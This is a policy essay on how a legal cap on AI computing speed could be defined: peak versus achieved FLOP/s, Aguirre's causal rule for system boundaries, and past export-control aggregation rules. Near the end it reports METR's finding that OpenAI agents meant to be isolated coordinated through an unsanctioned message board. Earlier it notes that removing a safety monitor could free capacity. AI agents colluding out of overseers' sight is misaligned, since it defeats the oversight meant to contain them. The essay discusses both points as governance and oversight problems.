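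A larger problem with all these benchmarks is that their designers expect entrants to want a high score, while an operator subject to a cap wants a low one. Dongarra and Luszczek supply a reference program for HPL-MxP but don't expect it to perform near the optimum, and they leave the tuning to the people who run it. An operator could run the program untuned, get a correct answer and report a low speed without falsifying anything. A benchmark score can therefore prove that hardware is able to exceed the cap, but not that it is unable to.

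Most large AI clusters have no Linpack score. ITPro cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest known AI data centers together have the computing power of 15.8 million H100s. If all their chips were H100s, their combined 64-bit peak would be more than 1,000 exaFLOPS. The combined Linpack score of all 500 machines on the November list is 19.57 exaFLOPS.

### Utilisation in training

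AI developers have their own way of comparing achieved speed with peak speed. The documentation of Google's MaxText training software, MaxText's *Performance metrics*, defines model FLOP utilisation (MFU) as:

MFU = model operations per second ÷ peak operations per second

The numerator of MFU includes only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, whatever the hardware or software does in practice. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. Two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. If 1,500 H100s train a model with 100 billion weights on a million tokens per second, they perform 6 × 10^17 model operations per second. The chips' combined dense 16-bit peak is 1.48 × 10^18 operations per second, so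 the MFU is 40 percent.

The chips may be doing more arithmetic than this. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all can take too much memory. Developers often discard them and calculate them again later, which can add as much as another full forward pass, or two more operations per weight. With a full extra pass, the chips in the example would perform 8 × 10^17 operations per second. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes the repeated work, so it would be 54 percent, while the MFU would still be 40 percent.

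A benchmarking paper by Google multiplies older utilisation figures by 0.75, the ratio of six operations to eight, to remove the recomputed work. In practice, developers may recompute only some of the results. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports an HFU of 57.8 percent and an MFU of 46 percent for a large model from 2022, so the chips did about a quarter more arithmetic than the model required.

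A limit on calculations per second, read literally, includes recomputed operations, so HFU is the relevant figure. But recomputation doesn't make a model more capable. Counting it would penalise developers for saving memory, and they could respond by buying chips with more memory. MFU is closer to a measure of useful work, but the regulator needs to know the model's structure and how many tokens it processes to calculate it.

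Utilisation in training has improved since the first large language models. Google's paper gives an MFU of 21 percent for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia's V100 chips. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, claims more than 50 percent on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and says public benchmarks usually show 35 to 45 percent. Poorly optimised work may reach only 10 to 20 percent.

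These figures describe training jobs while they run. A data center also has chips that are waiting for a job, restarting after a fault or loading data. In a 2026 conference paper on Google's AI chips, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues find critical gaps in the usual utilisation metrics and propose a measure for the entire fleet. If a job has an MFU of 45 percent but its chips spend a third of the month waiting, they average 30 percent over the month, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

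### Memory and inference

In inference, utilisation can fall below 1 percent, usually because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Suppose a task requires F operations and has to move B bytes from memory. The arithmetic takes at least F ÷ peak rate seconds, and moving the data takes at least B ÷ memory bandwidth seconds. Even if the chip does both at once, the task takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Dividing F by that time gives the highest rate the chip can attain:

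attainable rate = the lesser of peak rate and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte, F ÷ B. It depends on the task as well as the chip, so no specification sheet can list it.

Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Suppose the chip runs a model with 16-bit weights to generate text for one user. For each new token, the chip has to read every two-byte weight and use it in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. The chip can therefore perform at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, about 0.3 percent of its 989 trillion peak.

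With 8 billion 16-bit weights, for example, the H100 has to read 16 gigabytes per token and can generate at most about 209 tokens per second. Doubling its arithmetic speed would not raise that limit. Storing the weights in 8 bits would double the rate by halving what the chip has to read. The chip would still run at 0.3 percent of its peak, because its 8-bit peak is also twice as high.

Operators raise the rate by batching, or processing requests from many users at once. The chip then reads each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch, so a batch of fifty users gives fifty operations per byte, or 17 percent of peak. At about 295 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads, and in theory the chip reaches its full speed.

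In practice it usually falls short, because the chip also has to read data about each user's conversation, which other users can't share. If each conversation takes up one gigabyte, fifty users add 50 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of weights. The arithmetic on the weights then comes to only about twelve operations per byte read, or 4 percent of peak. The H100's 80 gigabytes of memory has room for only 64 such users, so this operator couldn't get near 295.

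A chip may run near its peak speed while a model reads a prompt, then drop below 1 percent of that peak while the model writes the answer. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens allows about 2,000 operations for each byte of weights, and the limit is arithmetic instead of memory. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in 2025, assigns the two phases to different chips, which raises the achieved rate without changing any chip's peak rate.

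Chips with faster memory complicate a peak-based limit further. Groq's LPU keeps its data on the chip and can move 150 terabytes per second. At one operation per byte, its memory could support up to 150 trillion operations per second, about 45 times as many as an H100's. An operator would need many of these chips to hold a large model, because each stores little data. But peak FLOP/s doesn't reflect this difference in memory speed, which matters a great deal if a regulator worries about one AI system thinking very fast.

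### Combining arithmetic and memory

One possible fix is to combine arithmetic speed and memory speed in a single rating. John McCalpin, then at IBM, considered how to do this for supercomputers in a 2003 talk, *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*. The talk was prompted by a new collection of tests from HPC Challenge, which included Linpack and a memory bandwidth test called STREAM but had no overall score. McCalpin argued that such a score must combine times, because any other way of combining rates has no diminishing returns.

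If a regulator rated the H100 by averaging its 989 trillion operations per second with its memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, the rating would be 496. Doubling the arithmetic speed would raise the rating to 991, but the chip would generate text for a single user no faster. Cutting the memory bandwidth by nine-tenths would lower the rating only to 495, but the chip would generate that text a tenth as fast.

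McCalpin instead divides the amount of each kind of work by the speed at which the machine does it, and adds up the resulting times. With x bytes of memory traffic per operation, his formula is:

balanced rate = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ peak rate + x ÷ memory bandwidth)

For an H100 generating text for one user, x is 1 and the balanced rate is 3.34 trillion operations per second. Doubling the arithmetic speed raises this rate by less than 0.2 percent. The balanced rate applies if the chip moves data and calculates in turn, whereas the earlier formula applies if it does both at once. The two results differ by at most a factor of two.

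McCalpin tried the approach on 939 published results from a benchmark of scientific programs. After he adjusted x for the size of each machine's cache (a small, fast memory on the processor), his formula predicted the scores with a typical error of 16 percent. He had chosen the values of x to fit those same results, so this is weaker evidence than predicting new results would be. He acknowledged that those values might not suit typical supercomputer programs.

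The difficulty for a legal limit is choosing x. McCalpin illustrated this with two IBM machines and a version of the formula that also includes network traffic. With long messages between processors, the first machine scored 45 billion operations per second and the second 23 billion. With short messages, the first scored 13 billion and the second 21 billion. The figures were only illustrative, but a real rating would have the same problem, because an H100 could look slow if the regulator assumed one user and fast if it assumed three hundred.

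*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that memory speed and the connections between chips affect what a cluster can do, but would use them for secondary checks and investigations because they are too complex and variable to be the main trigger. This seems right for a cap that has to be easy to apply. A regulator can still set a separate limit on memory bandwidth, which needs no assumption about x. One test in the US export rules sets separate ceilings of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth.

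### What each choice would reward

Suppose a country caps AI clusters at 10^20 operations per second, measured as dense 16-bit peak. A company may then own about 101,000 H100s. If it uses them all to write text for one user per chip, they perform only 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second, so their peak speed is almost 300 times their actual speed. The company would also have to count chips kept as spares. The cap gives it a strong incentive to improve utilisation, which is the only way to get more calculations from a fixed number of chips.

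If the cap applies to the achieved rate, the company may own about 253,000 H100s, provided they run at 40 percent of peak. A competitor whose better software reaches 50 percent may own only 202,000. Both clusters run at the same rate, but the less efficient company has spare capacity. If it later improves its software to reach 50 percent, its rate rises to 1.25 × 10^20 calculations per second, which exceeds the legal cap even though it has bought no more chips.

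The spare capacity can be very large where memory is the bottleneck. At one operation per byte, an achieved rate of 10^20 would require 30 million H100s, more than the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Such a cluster would comply with the cap as long as each chip served one user. If the operator batched requests or started training, the cluster could exceed the cap more than a hundredfold, perhaps before an inspector noticed.

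Enforcing an achieved-rate limit would also require inspectors to monitor what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can run below the limit at one time and above it at another. This monitoring could expose details such as model size and batch size, which developers may regard as trade secrets. Enforcing a peak-based limit requires an inventory of the chips, which is much less intrusive.

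As a compromise, a regulator might assume a standard utilisation, such as the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues use to estimate training costs. If the same figure is applied to every operator, the limit is still based on peak speed. At an assumed 50 percent utilisation, a cap of 10^20 achieved operations per second is the same as a cap of 2 × 10^20 on peak.

Peak speed is the better basis for a prohibition. It overstates how fast many clusters run, but a legislature can allow for that by setting a higher limit, whereas it cannot easily prevent an operator from using idle capacity. Achieved speed is more useful as a second limit on clusters that inspectors already monitor. It could hold a large cluster to a lower speed than its hardware permits, which a peak-based limit can do only by requiring the operator to remove chips.

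## Drawing the boundary of one AI system

A cap on the speed of "an AI system" has to specify where one system ends and the next begins. The same data center can spread one large model over all its chips, host ten unrelated models or run thousands of copies of one model. The operator can switch between these arrangements in software.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines an AI system as one or more AI models combined with other software to accomplish a specific task. Under this definition, GPT-4o is a model, and the version of ChatGPT built on it is a system. The definition isn't precise enough for a limit on calculations per second, because ChatGPT answers unrelated requests from huge numbers of people, and it is unclear whether this counts as one task or millions.

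Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives several descriptions of what he wants to limit. He proposes a rate limit for an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", a cap on the computing rate of model outputs, and reports on the speed of each model. His appendix on compute accounting has the most explicit rule so far for deciding which calculations belong together.

### Aguirre's causal rule

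Aguirre starts from a single output, such as an answer, and works backwards. The output's compute causal graph is the set of digital calculations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the calculations that trained the model, prepared its input and produced the answer. If another AI model wrote part of the input or training data, the graph also includes the calculations behind that material, traced back in the same way. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. A calculation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it could not have affected the output.

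Output Compute is the total number of operations in this graph, including training. The Inference Compute Rate is how fast that total grows over a series of outputs:

Inference Compute Rate = operations used to produce the next output ÷ time between the outputs

The graph of every output includes training, so training adds to Output Compute but cancels out when the rate is calculated. Aguirre would cap Output Compute at 10^27 FLOP and the rate at 10^20 FLOP/s.

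To test the rule, suppose a model has 100 billion weights and took 10^25 operations to train. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^11 operations.

### One user, then a million

When the model writes for one person, each token depends on all the tokens before it. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token and 100 tokens per second, the graph grows at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a five-millionth of the cap. A thousand-token answer adds 2 × 10^14 operations to the 10^25 from training, which hardly changes the total.

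Anthropic runs an automatic monitor that checks every action by the AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions towards a goal) on its main internal platform before the action takes effect, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The monitor can block an action, so its calculations belong to the causal graph and count towards the agent's rate. An operator close to the cap could therefore gain speed by removing the monitor. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers exclude from development totals any work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. A speed limit would need a similar exemption.

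Suppose a million people use the model at once, on shared chips, for unrelated purposes. One person's question does not affect another's answer, apart from small rounding differences that can depend on how many requests a chip handles together. Under the causal rule, each conversation counts separately, at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the operator is far below the cap however many customers it has.

*Keep the Future Human* also says that, for a single network running at a steady rate, the Inference Compute Rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This approximation gives a very different result. The million conversations together take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the chips run at 10 percent utilisation, the cluster's peak speed is 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or twice the cap.

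The discrepancy arises because Aguirre doesn't specify which outputs form a series. If a series is one conversation, the formula gives 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If it is everything the model writes for anyone, a new token appears every hundred-millionth of a second, and the formula gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The approximation and his hardware estimates, which equate a reporting threshold with a number of chips, fit the second case. But his description of the rate as the change in Output Compute only makes sense within one conversation, because tokens written for different people don't build on each other. Output Compute falls when a short answer to one person follows a long answer to someone else.

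A cap that applies to each conversation doesn't limit how many copies of the system can run at once. Applying the cap to the whole cluster instead could put a company over the legal limit just because its chatbot gained customers.

Even unrelated conversations share some calculations. Operators often process a standard set of instructions once and cache the result for every user. For instructions of 10,000 tokens, that takes 2 × 10^15 operations, which the chips perform once but which belong to a million causal graphs. All the answers also share the same training run. Their Output Compute figures are therefore valid individually but can't be added together. An inspector who added them up for a million answers would get 10^31 operations, almost all of them the same training run counted a million times.

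The conversations are no longer separate if the model learns from them. If the operator retrains the model every night on that day's conversations, each answer the next day depends on everything the model did that day, about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. At that pace, Output Compute would pass 10^27 in about nineteen months, without any single large training run. The users wrote only the questions, and the model also trains on its own answers. This weakens any argument by the operator that the users' messages are significant human input, which would end the tracing each day.

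### Models that call other models and tools

Suppose an agent sends a question to fifty copies of the example model, waits ten seconds while each writes a thousand tokens, and then uses the replies. The copies perform 10^16 operations in those ten seconds, which adds 10^15 FLOP/s to the agent's rate. These operations count even if the copies run on another company's chips. Counting only the agent's own model would leave out almost all of the operations.

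Tools make the boundary harder to draw, because the causal graph also includes calculations outside neural networks. A search result depends on the calculations that indexed the web, and a weather forecast depends on a supercomputer's simulation. Taken literally, the rule includes those calculations whenever an agent looks up the result or the forecast. A regulator would probably want to exclude ordinary software, but the definition's only cut-off is human input.

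The agent's operator may also not know how much arithmetic an outside model did, but it does know what it paid. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on context and the market price of computing. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a more exact solution, in which every output would eventually carry cryptographically attested figures for its total computation and its speed.

Such labels would help, but they would have to identify the training run as well as its size, so that the same run isn't counted more than once. If an agent reads a hundred answers from the example model, each labeled 10^25, the labels add up to 10^27 and the agent appears to have reached the cap, even though the training happened once and the true total is barely above 10^25.

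*Keep the Future Human* calls on the countries that host AI systems to cap the computation behind model outputs, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for complying when several companies' models contribute to one result. For example, a user could write a short script that divides a problem among five companies' models and combines the replies. Only the user would be able to see the whole system, because each company would see only its own part.

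### Many copies on one task

Aguirre worries that superintelligent systems could "form aggregates" much larger and more effective than groups of people. A speed limit on each copy does not address this, but the causal rule does. Once one copy has read a message from another, all the computation that produced the message is part of the graph of the reader's next output.

The rate is less clear than the total. Suppose a thousand copies of the example model each work alone for an hour, and one more copy then combines their results. The thousand copies have performed 7.2 × 10^19 operations. If the combining copy produced nothing during that hour, the formula divides the work by an hour and gives 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If it produced some other output ten seconds before the combined result, the formula divides the same work by ten seconds and gives 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The operator could choose the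 lower figure by having the combining copy produce no output during the hour. The law could prevent this by specifying a fixed period over which to average the rate.

Groups of this size already exist. Mint reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At the example model's speed, together they would perform 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is less than 1 percent of the cap and below the 10^18 FLOP/s at which operators would have to report. The real figure could be many times higher, since larger models need more arithmetic per token.

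Whether these agents are one system depends on what connects them. They work for the same company, so some of them presumably read code or results that others have written. A shared file links two agents just as a message does. If one agent edits a program that another wrote last week, the earlier work is part of the edit's graph. After a few months, most of the agents could be linked this way, even if they had never exchanged messages.

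The causal rule treats all links between agents alike, so an agent that once read a single line from another counts as equally connected to it as an agent that consults it every second. A regulator could require a minimum amount of exchange before two agents count as one system. Operators would then have a reason to keep exchanges just below that minimum, perhaps by having their agents write shorter messages.

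### Stored outputs

An AI system can also benefit from computation done earlier for another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Keep the Future Human* adds the computation used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total. Casper and colleagues do the same, and consider a standard that leaves it out highly limited. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling a more powerful model, R1, and that the budget left out the computation used to train R1.

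When a system reads a stored output, its rate depends on whether the earlier computation counts. Suppose a model used 10^18 operations on a hard problem last week, enough for five million tokens of reasoning, and saved the answer. Today another system reads that answer in a hundredth of a second. If the rate measures growth in Output Compute, it jumps to 10^20 FLOP/s, exactly the cap, and falls back to almost nothing when the system uses the same answer again. If the rate measures only the arithmetic done since the previous output, it barely changes. Aguirre presents these as the same quantity, but they are equal only when all the calculation is new.

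Counting only new arithmetic is the better choice for a speed limit, because that is what the chips are doing at the time and what a meter could record. It lets an operator prepare answers in advance, but the operator must do so at a legal speed, and that work still counts toward the cap on Output Compute. The rule is weakest for systems such as trading programs, which could react much faster than their rated speed suggests if they had a large enough library of prepared responses.

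Much stored AI output is on the public web, usually with no record of which model wrote it. Casper and colleagues would exempt the computation behind open resources that a developer gets for free, because records of their origin are often inconsistent and everyone else can use them too. They suggest still counting the computation behind resources that the developer itself released recently, for instance within six months before development began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. Aguirre's definition has no exemption for open material, so the count for a model trained on today's web would include the calculations behind every chatbot text in its training data that no human had significantly changed.

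### What counts as significant human input

The human cut-off excludes either all of the earlier computation or none of it. Suppose one model uses 10^18 operations to write a report, which an analyst then edits and gives to a second model. The second model's graph includes all of those operations if the analyst only corrected the spelling, but none of them if the edits are significant. Aguirre doesn't define "significant". A regulator could measure the share of the text that changed or the time the person spent on it, but a company could satisfy either test by paying people to make pointless edits.

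The rule works awkwardly when a person approves something without editing it, which is common. A manager who reads AI-written code and accepts it has not changed the input, so the tracing continues. But *Keep the Future Human* gives more weight to human judgement when a developer trains several models and keeps one. If a person decides which to discard, the discarded models don't count. Ten training runs of 10^26 operations would then total 10^26 if a person picks the best model and 10^27, the cap, if a program does, even if both choose the highest test score.

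This exception also conflicts with the causal definition. If one of the discarded models had scored higher, the developer would have kept it, so its training could have changed the output. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches because developers could use the exception to hide substantial parts of their work. Their position is more consistent and harder to exploit.

For a single agent the cut-off hardly affects the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in its longest sessions the programming agent Claude Code worked for over 45 minutes before stopping, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. In 45 minutes the example model performs about 5 × 10^16 operations, which is negligible next to the 10^25 used to train it. The cut-off matters much more when models learn from each other's outputs over many generations, or when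 thousands of agents build on each other's files.

Companies already rate how much humans contribute to AI work. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4, according to Mint. A regulator could decide that human direction at AL3 ends the tracing but supervision at AL4 doesn't. But Anthropic's ratings describe the company's work as a whole, and it based them on internal records such as Slack messages. A legal limit would need a decision about each output or dataset, and the company making that decision would benefit from overstating the human contribution.

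### Simpler boundaries

A regulator might give up on tracing causes and choose a boundary that is easier to find in records, but each such boundary counts some things twice and omits others.

| Boundary | What it adds together | What it may count twice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Everything that could have changed an output | Training and caches that several outputs share | Work from before a significant human change |
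| Model | All copies of one set of weights | A chip's peak speed, if the chip hosts several models | Other models and tools it calls, and near-identical versions |
| Task | All work towards one job | Results that two tasks share | Every other task running at the same time |
| Operator | Everything one company runs | Rented chips, if owner and tenant both report them | Partners and outside services |
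| Account | Everything a provider bills to one customer | Resold computing, on the reseller's account and its customer's | The same customer's other accounts |
| Cluster | Everything on one group of connected chips | Nothing, if each chip belongs to one cluster | Calls to models on other clusters |

An operator could easily escape a per-model limit by fine-tuning one model into a hundred slightly different versions and claiming a separate allowance for each. Casper and colleagues suggest regulating developers or "model families" for this reason, though they don't work out how to tell where a family ends. A per-model limit is also hard to apply to models that anyone can download, because thousands of unrelated operators may run the same weights and none of them knows the combined rate.

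A limit per task comes closest to capturing the effort that goes into one purpose, which is what the causal rule is meant to capture. But it depends heavily on how the operator describes the work. A company developing a drug could accurately describe the project as one task or as ten thousand.

Cloud companies could apply a limit per account with data they mostly have. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes compute accounting, in which a provider estimates how much computing a customer has used on a cluster. For example, the provider can record how busy each chip's cores are and for how long, and multiply by their peak capacity. The speed of the rented cluster and the length of the rental give the customer's "compute budget". The customer can use that budget for one large job or many small ones, so the provider would also need workload classification to match the usage to particular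 jobs. A limit per account does not work if the customer opens a second account with another provider.

A limit per operator prevents a company from evading the cap by splitting its work among accounts or models. But it also treats a million unrelated conversations as one system, and two companies could still cooperate while each stays under the cap. Casper and colleagues count several legal entities as one developer if they have a formal partnership. This definition covers joint ventures but not companies that cooperate informally.

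The cluster is the only boundary in the table that an inspector can apply without knowing anything about the software, though it raises questions about wiring and ownership. If a cluster's peak speed is below the cap, no system that runs entirely on it can exceed the cap, however the system's boundary is drawn. Aguirre's approximation is therefore more useful as an upper bound on a system's speed than as an estimate of it.

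The software boundary then matters only for clusters faster than the cap and for systems that call models elsewhere. For a fast cluster, a regulator could presume that everything on it is one system and let the operator prove otherwise. This would follow Aguirre's instruction to assume a connection unless there is a clear reason not to, and would put the burden of proof on the party that knows the software best. A company with a million unrelated users could probably use its design documents and logs to show that its cluster runs more than one system.

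The operator should have to show that the copies cannot communicate, not just that it didn't intend them to. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had been coordinating through an unsanctioned message board, so a system's actual boundary may differ from the one its operator intended.

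## Adding up the speed of connected machines

An inspector who uses the cluster as the boundary has to decide which chips belong to it and how to combine their speeds. Governments have written aggregation rules since 1991, at first to control exports of fast computers. Nearly all start from peak rates. They differ mainly in how they distinguish one large machine from many small ones. The criterion may be the type of network, the network's speed, the physical space, the owner or a shared job.

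### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, US officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A version of *Category 4* from about 2001, the computer chapter of the US control list, sets out the calculation.

The exporter first finds the rate R of every "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit. For floating-point numbers, R is the unit's addition rate or its multiplication rate, whichever is faster. A unit that adds and multiplies in the same cycle counts as two elements. The exporter then adjusts each rate for word length, which is the bit length of the numbers:

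theoretical performance (TP) = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

CTP gave a 64-bit operation a weight of 1, a 16-bit operation 0.5 and an 8-bit operation about 0.42. In TPP, an 8-bit operation has only an eighth of the weight of a 64-bit one, so CTP gave operations on short numbers far more relative weight than TPP does.

The last step combines the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

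The coefficients (C) discount the speed that processors lose when they work together. If the elements share memory, each one after the first counts at 0.75. If they don't, elements 2 to 32 count at 0.75, elements 33 to 64 at 0.60, elements 65 to 256 at 0.45 and all later ones at 0.30. A thousand equal processors therefore count as about 750 if they share memory and 353 if they don't.

Slow links reduced the score further. For elements without shared memory, the exporter divided the speed of an element's data links by 20 megabytes per second and multiplied the coefficient by the result, which was capped at 1. Links of 10 megabytes per second therefore halved a processor's coefficient, although the reduction did not apply to elements 2 to 12 if they were fast enough. The exporter did not add together the speeds of computers joined only by an ordinary local network.

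CTP was meant to model how well processors cooperate, but it was based on the hardware of 1991. A link of 20 megabytes per second, or 0.16 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), earned full credit, though many home internet connections today are much faster. The thresholds became outdated even faster, and the main control level rose 730-fold in about six years. It was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and then rose to 2,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). It was 6,500 in the version of *Category 4* from about 2001. In December 2003 it rose from 28,000 to 190,000, according to the bureau's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

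The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported complaints that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, but found no consensus on a replacement. Officials had been considering alternatives since 1999. One was to count processors, and others would have included the speed of memory or of the links between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

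The bureau complained mainly that CTP made cheap computers look too powerful. By then, ordinary PC processors had multimedia instructions that worked on short numbers, and counting those instructions could double a machine's apparent capacity for scientific work. Officials therefore wanted short numbers out of the formula. AI now runs mostly on short numbers, so a regulator of AI who left them out would understate a machine's capacity.

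### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed on it in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. A processor that can't handle such numbers has an R of zero. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Officials chose 0.9 after analysing Linpack and other programs, and they described 0.3 as a rough approximation. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The main control level was 0.75 WT.

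APP counts connected processors either fully or not at all, with no sliding discount for large groups. Under Note 5, exporters don't add up the speeds of processors connected by local or wide area networks, shared input and output devices, or software. Under Note 6, they must add up the speeds of processors that share memory or work together through "specially designed hardware".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) shows how much depends on this distinction. One of its examples is a cluster of servers connected by Ethernet, the standard office and data-center network. Each server has four AMD Opteron processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles per second and perform two operations per cycle:

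- One processor: 2.6 billion × 2 = 0.0052 teraFLOPS, and 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT
- One server: 4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT
- Any number of servers on Ethernet: 0.00624 WT

The Cray XT3 supercomputer used AMD processors with the same clock speed and the same number of operations per cycle, but Cray connected them with its own network. Note 6 therefore applies, and an XT3 with 4,096 processors rates 6.39 WT, more than eight times the control level. An XT3 crossed that level at 481 processors. A cluster of 1,024 of the Ethernet servers also contains 4,096 processors, but its rating would be about a thousand times lower, and adding more of these servers could never raise it above the control level.

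Some machines used both kinds of network. The largest SGI Altix 4700 had 10,240 processors in twenty groups of 512. SGI's own network connected the processors within a group, and standard networks connected the groups. The guide counts only the largest group and rates the machine at 0.98 WT, the same as a machine with 512 processors. Adding up all twenty groups would give 19.7 WT. If SGI had used forty groups of 256 instead, the whole machine would have been rated at 0.49 WT, below the control level.

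Standard networks were exempt for a practical reason, because the United States could not keep Ethernet from other countries, though it could still withhold a Cray network. In explaining the 0.75 level, the bureau pointed out that Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already on the Top500 list. The rule therefore partly reflected which machines the United States could withhold, and only partly which processors could work as one.

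That makes APP a poor model for a limit on AI. The servers in large AI clusters usually communicate over Ethernet or InfiniBand, and the guide puts both under Note 5. An H100 reaches 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 20 WT with the 0.3 weight, which is 27 times the 2006 control level. A server with eight H100s rates 161 WT, and so does a cluster of 12,500 such servers, with 100,000 chips. A chip's rating would drop to zero if its maker removed 64-bit arithmetic.

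The guide also leaves out processors that the manufacturer reserves as spares, provided the programmer can't use them. This exclusion would be risky in a cap on AI clusters, because an operator could label part of a cluster as spare and use it later.

### A physical space

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in its export controls on China, defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaFLOPS at 64 bits, or 200 petaFLOPS at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, enough room for 400 large server racks. Around 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

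An inspector can apply this rule with a tape measure and a parts list. Unlike APP, it doesn't exempt machines for using a standard network, so it covers most AI clusters of that size. But the rule limits density, so an operator can comply by spreading the chips out. If each eight-chip H100 server has its own 6.5 cubic metres of space, no 41,600 cubic feet of the building contains 100 petaFLOPS at 64 bits, however many servers there are. The operator would pay for a larger hall and longer cables, but the cluster would lose little speed because signals cross a hall in well under a millionth of a second.

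Chip designs have also moved away from the 64-bit measure. A Rubin has almost nine times the TPP of an H100 but about the same ordinary 64-bit speed, so a hall full of Rubin chips would rate about the same on that measure as a hall with the same number of H100s.

### A fast network in one data center

Executive Order 14110 applied to sets of machines in a single data center that were "transitively connected" by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Transitive connections can run through other machines, so if server A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. Without this condition, an operator could have avoided the rule by wiring servers in a chain.

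The order's wording leaves open whether 100 Gbit/s refers to one cable or to all the cables between two machines. A company could connect its servers with eight cables of exactly 100 Gbit/s each and argue that none of them is over the limit. The order also doesn't state a numerical precision, so the owner of a data center with 60,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether to report it.

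In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports regular and raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Servers with H100s usually have a 400 Gbit/s connection for each chip, so a typical H100 cluster would have exceeded both the old threshold and the new one. The higher threshold would have been easier for an operator to stay below by choosing slower networking. The proposal never became a final rule, because President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

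Both versions use network speed to identify machines that can train a model together, which fairly described the largest training runs in 2023. Neither covers a company that connects two data centers, unless they count as a single site.

### Counting by owner

The next US rule set limits that did not depend on whether chips were connected to each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. One of its exceptions, *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence.

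The exception adds up the TPP of every eligible chip that all exporters send to one "ultimate consignee", which it defines as the parent company with ultimate ownership. A buyer therefore can't get a second allowance by using another supplier or ordering through a subsidiary. The chips count in full whether they are in one cluster or spread across several offices.

However, the exception limits yearly deliveries, not the total speed of the chips a buyer owns. A company that uses its full allowance for five years ends up with the equivalent of 8,500 H100s, and the formula gives the same result whether or not the company connects them all. The formula also doesn't combine the chips of two unrelated companies that join their clusters. The allowance covers fewer of the faster chips, about 450 Blackwell Ultras or 190 Rubins a year.

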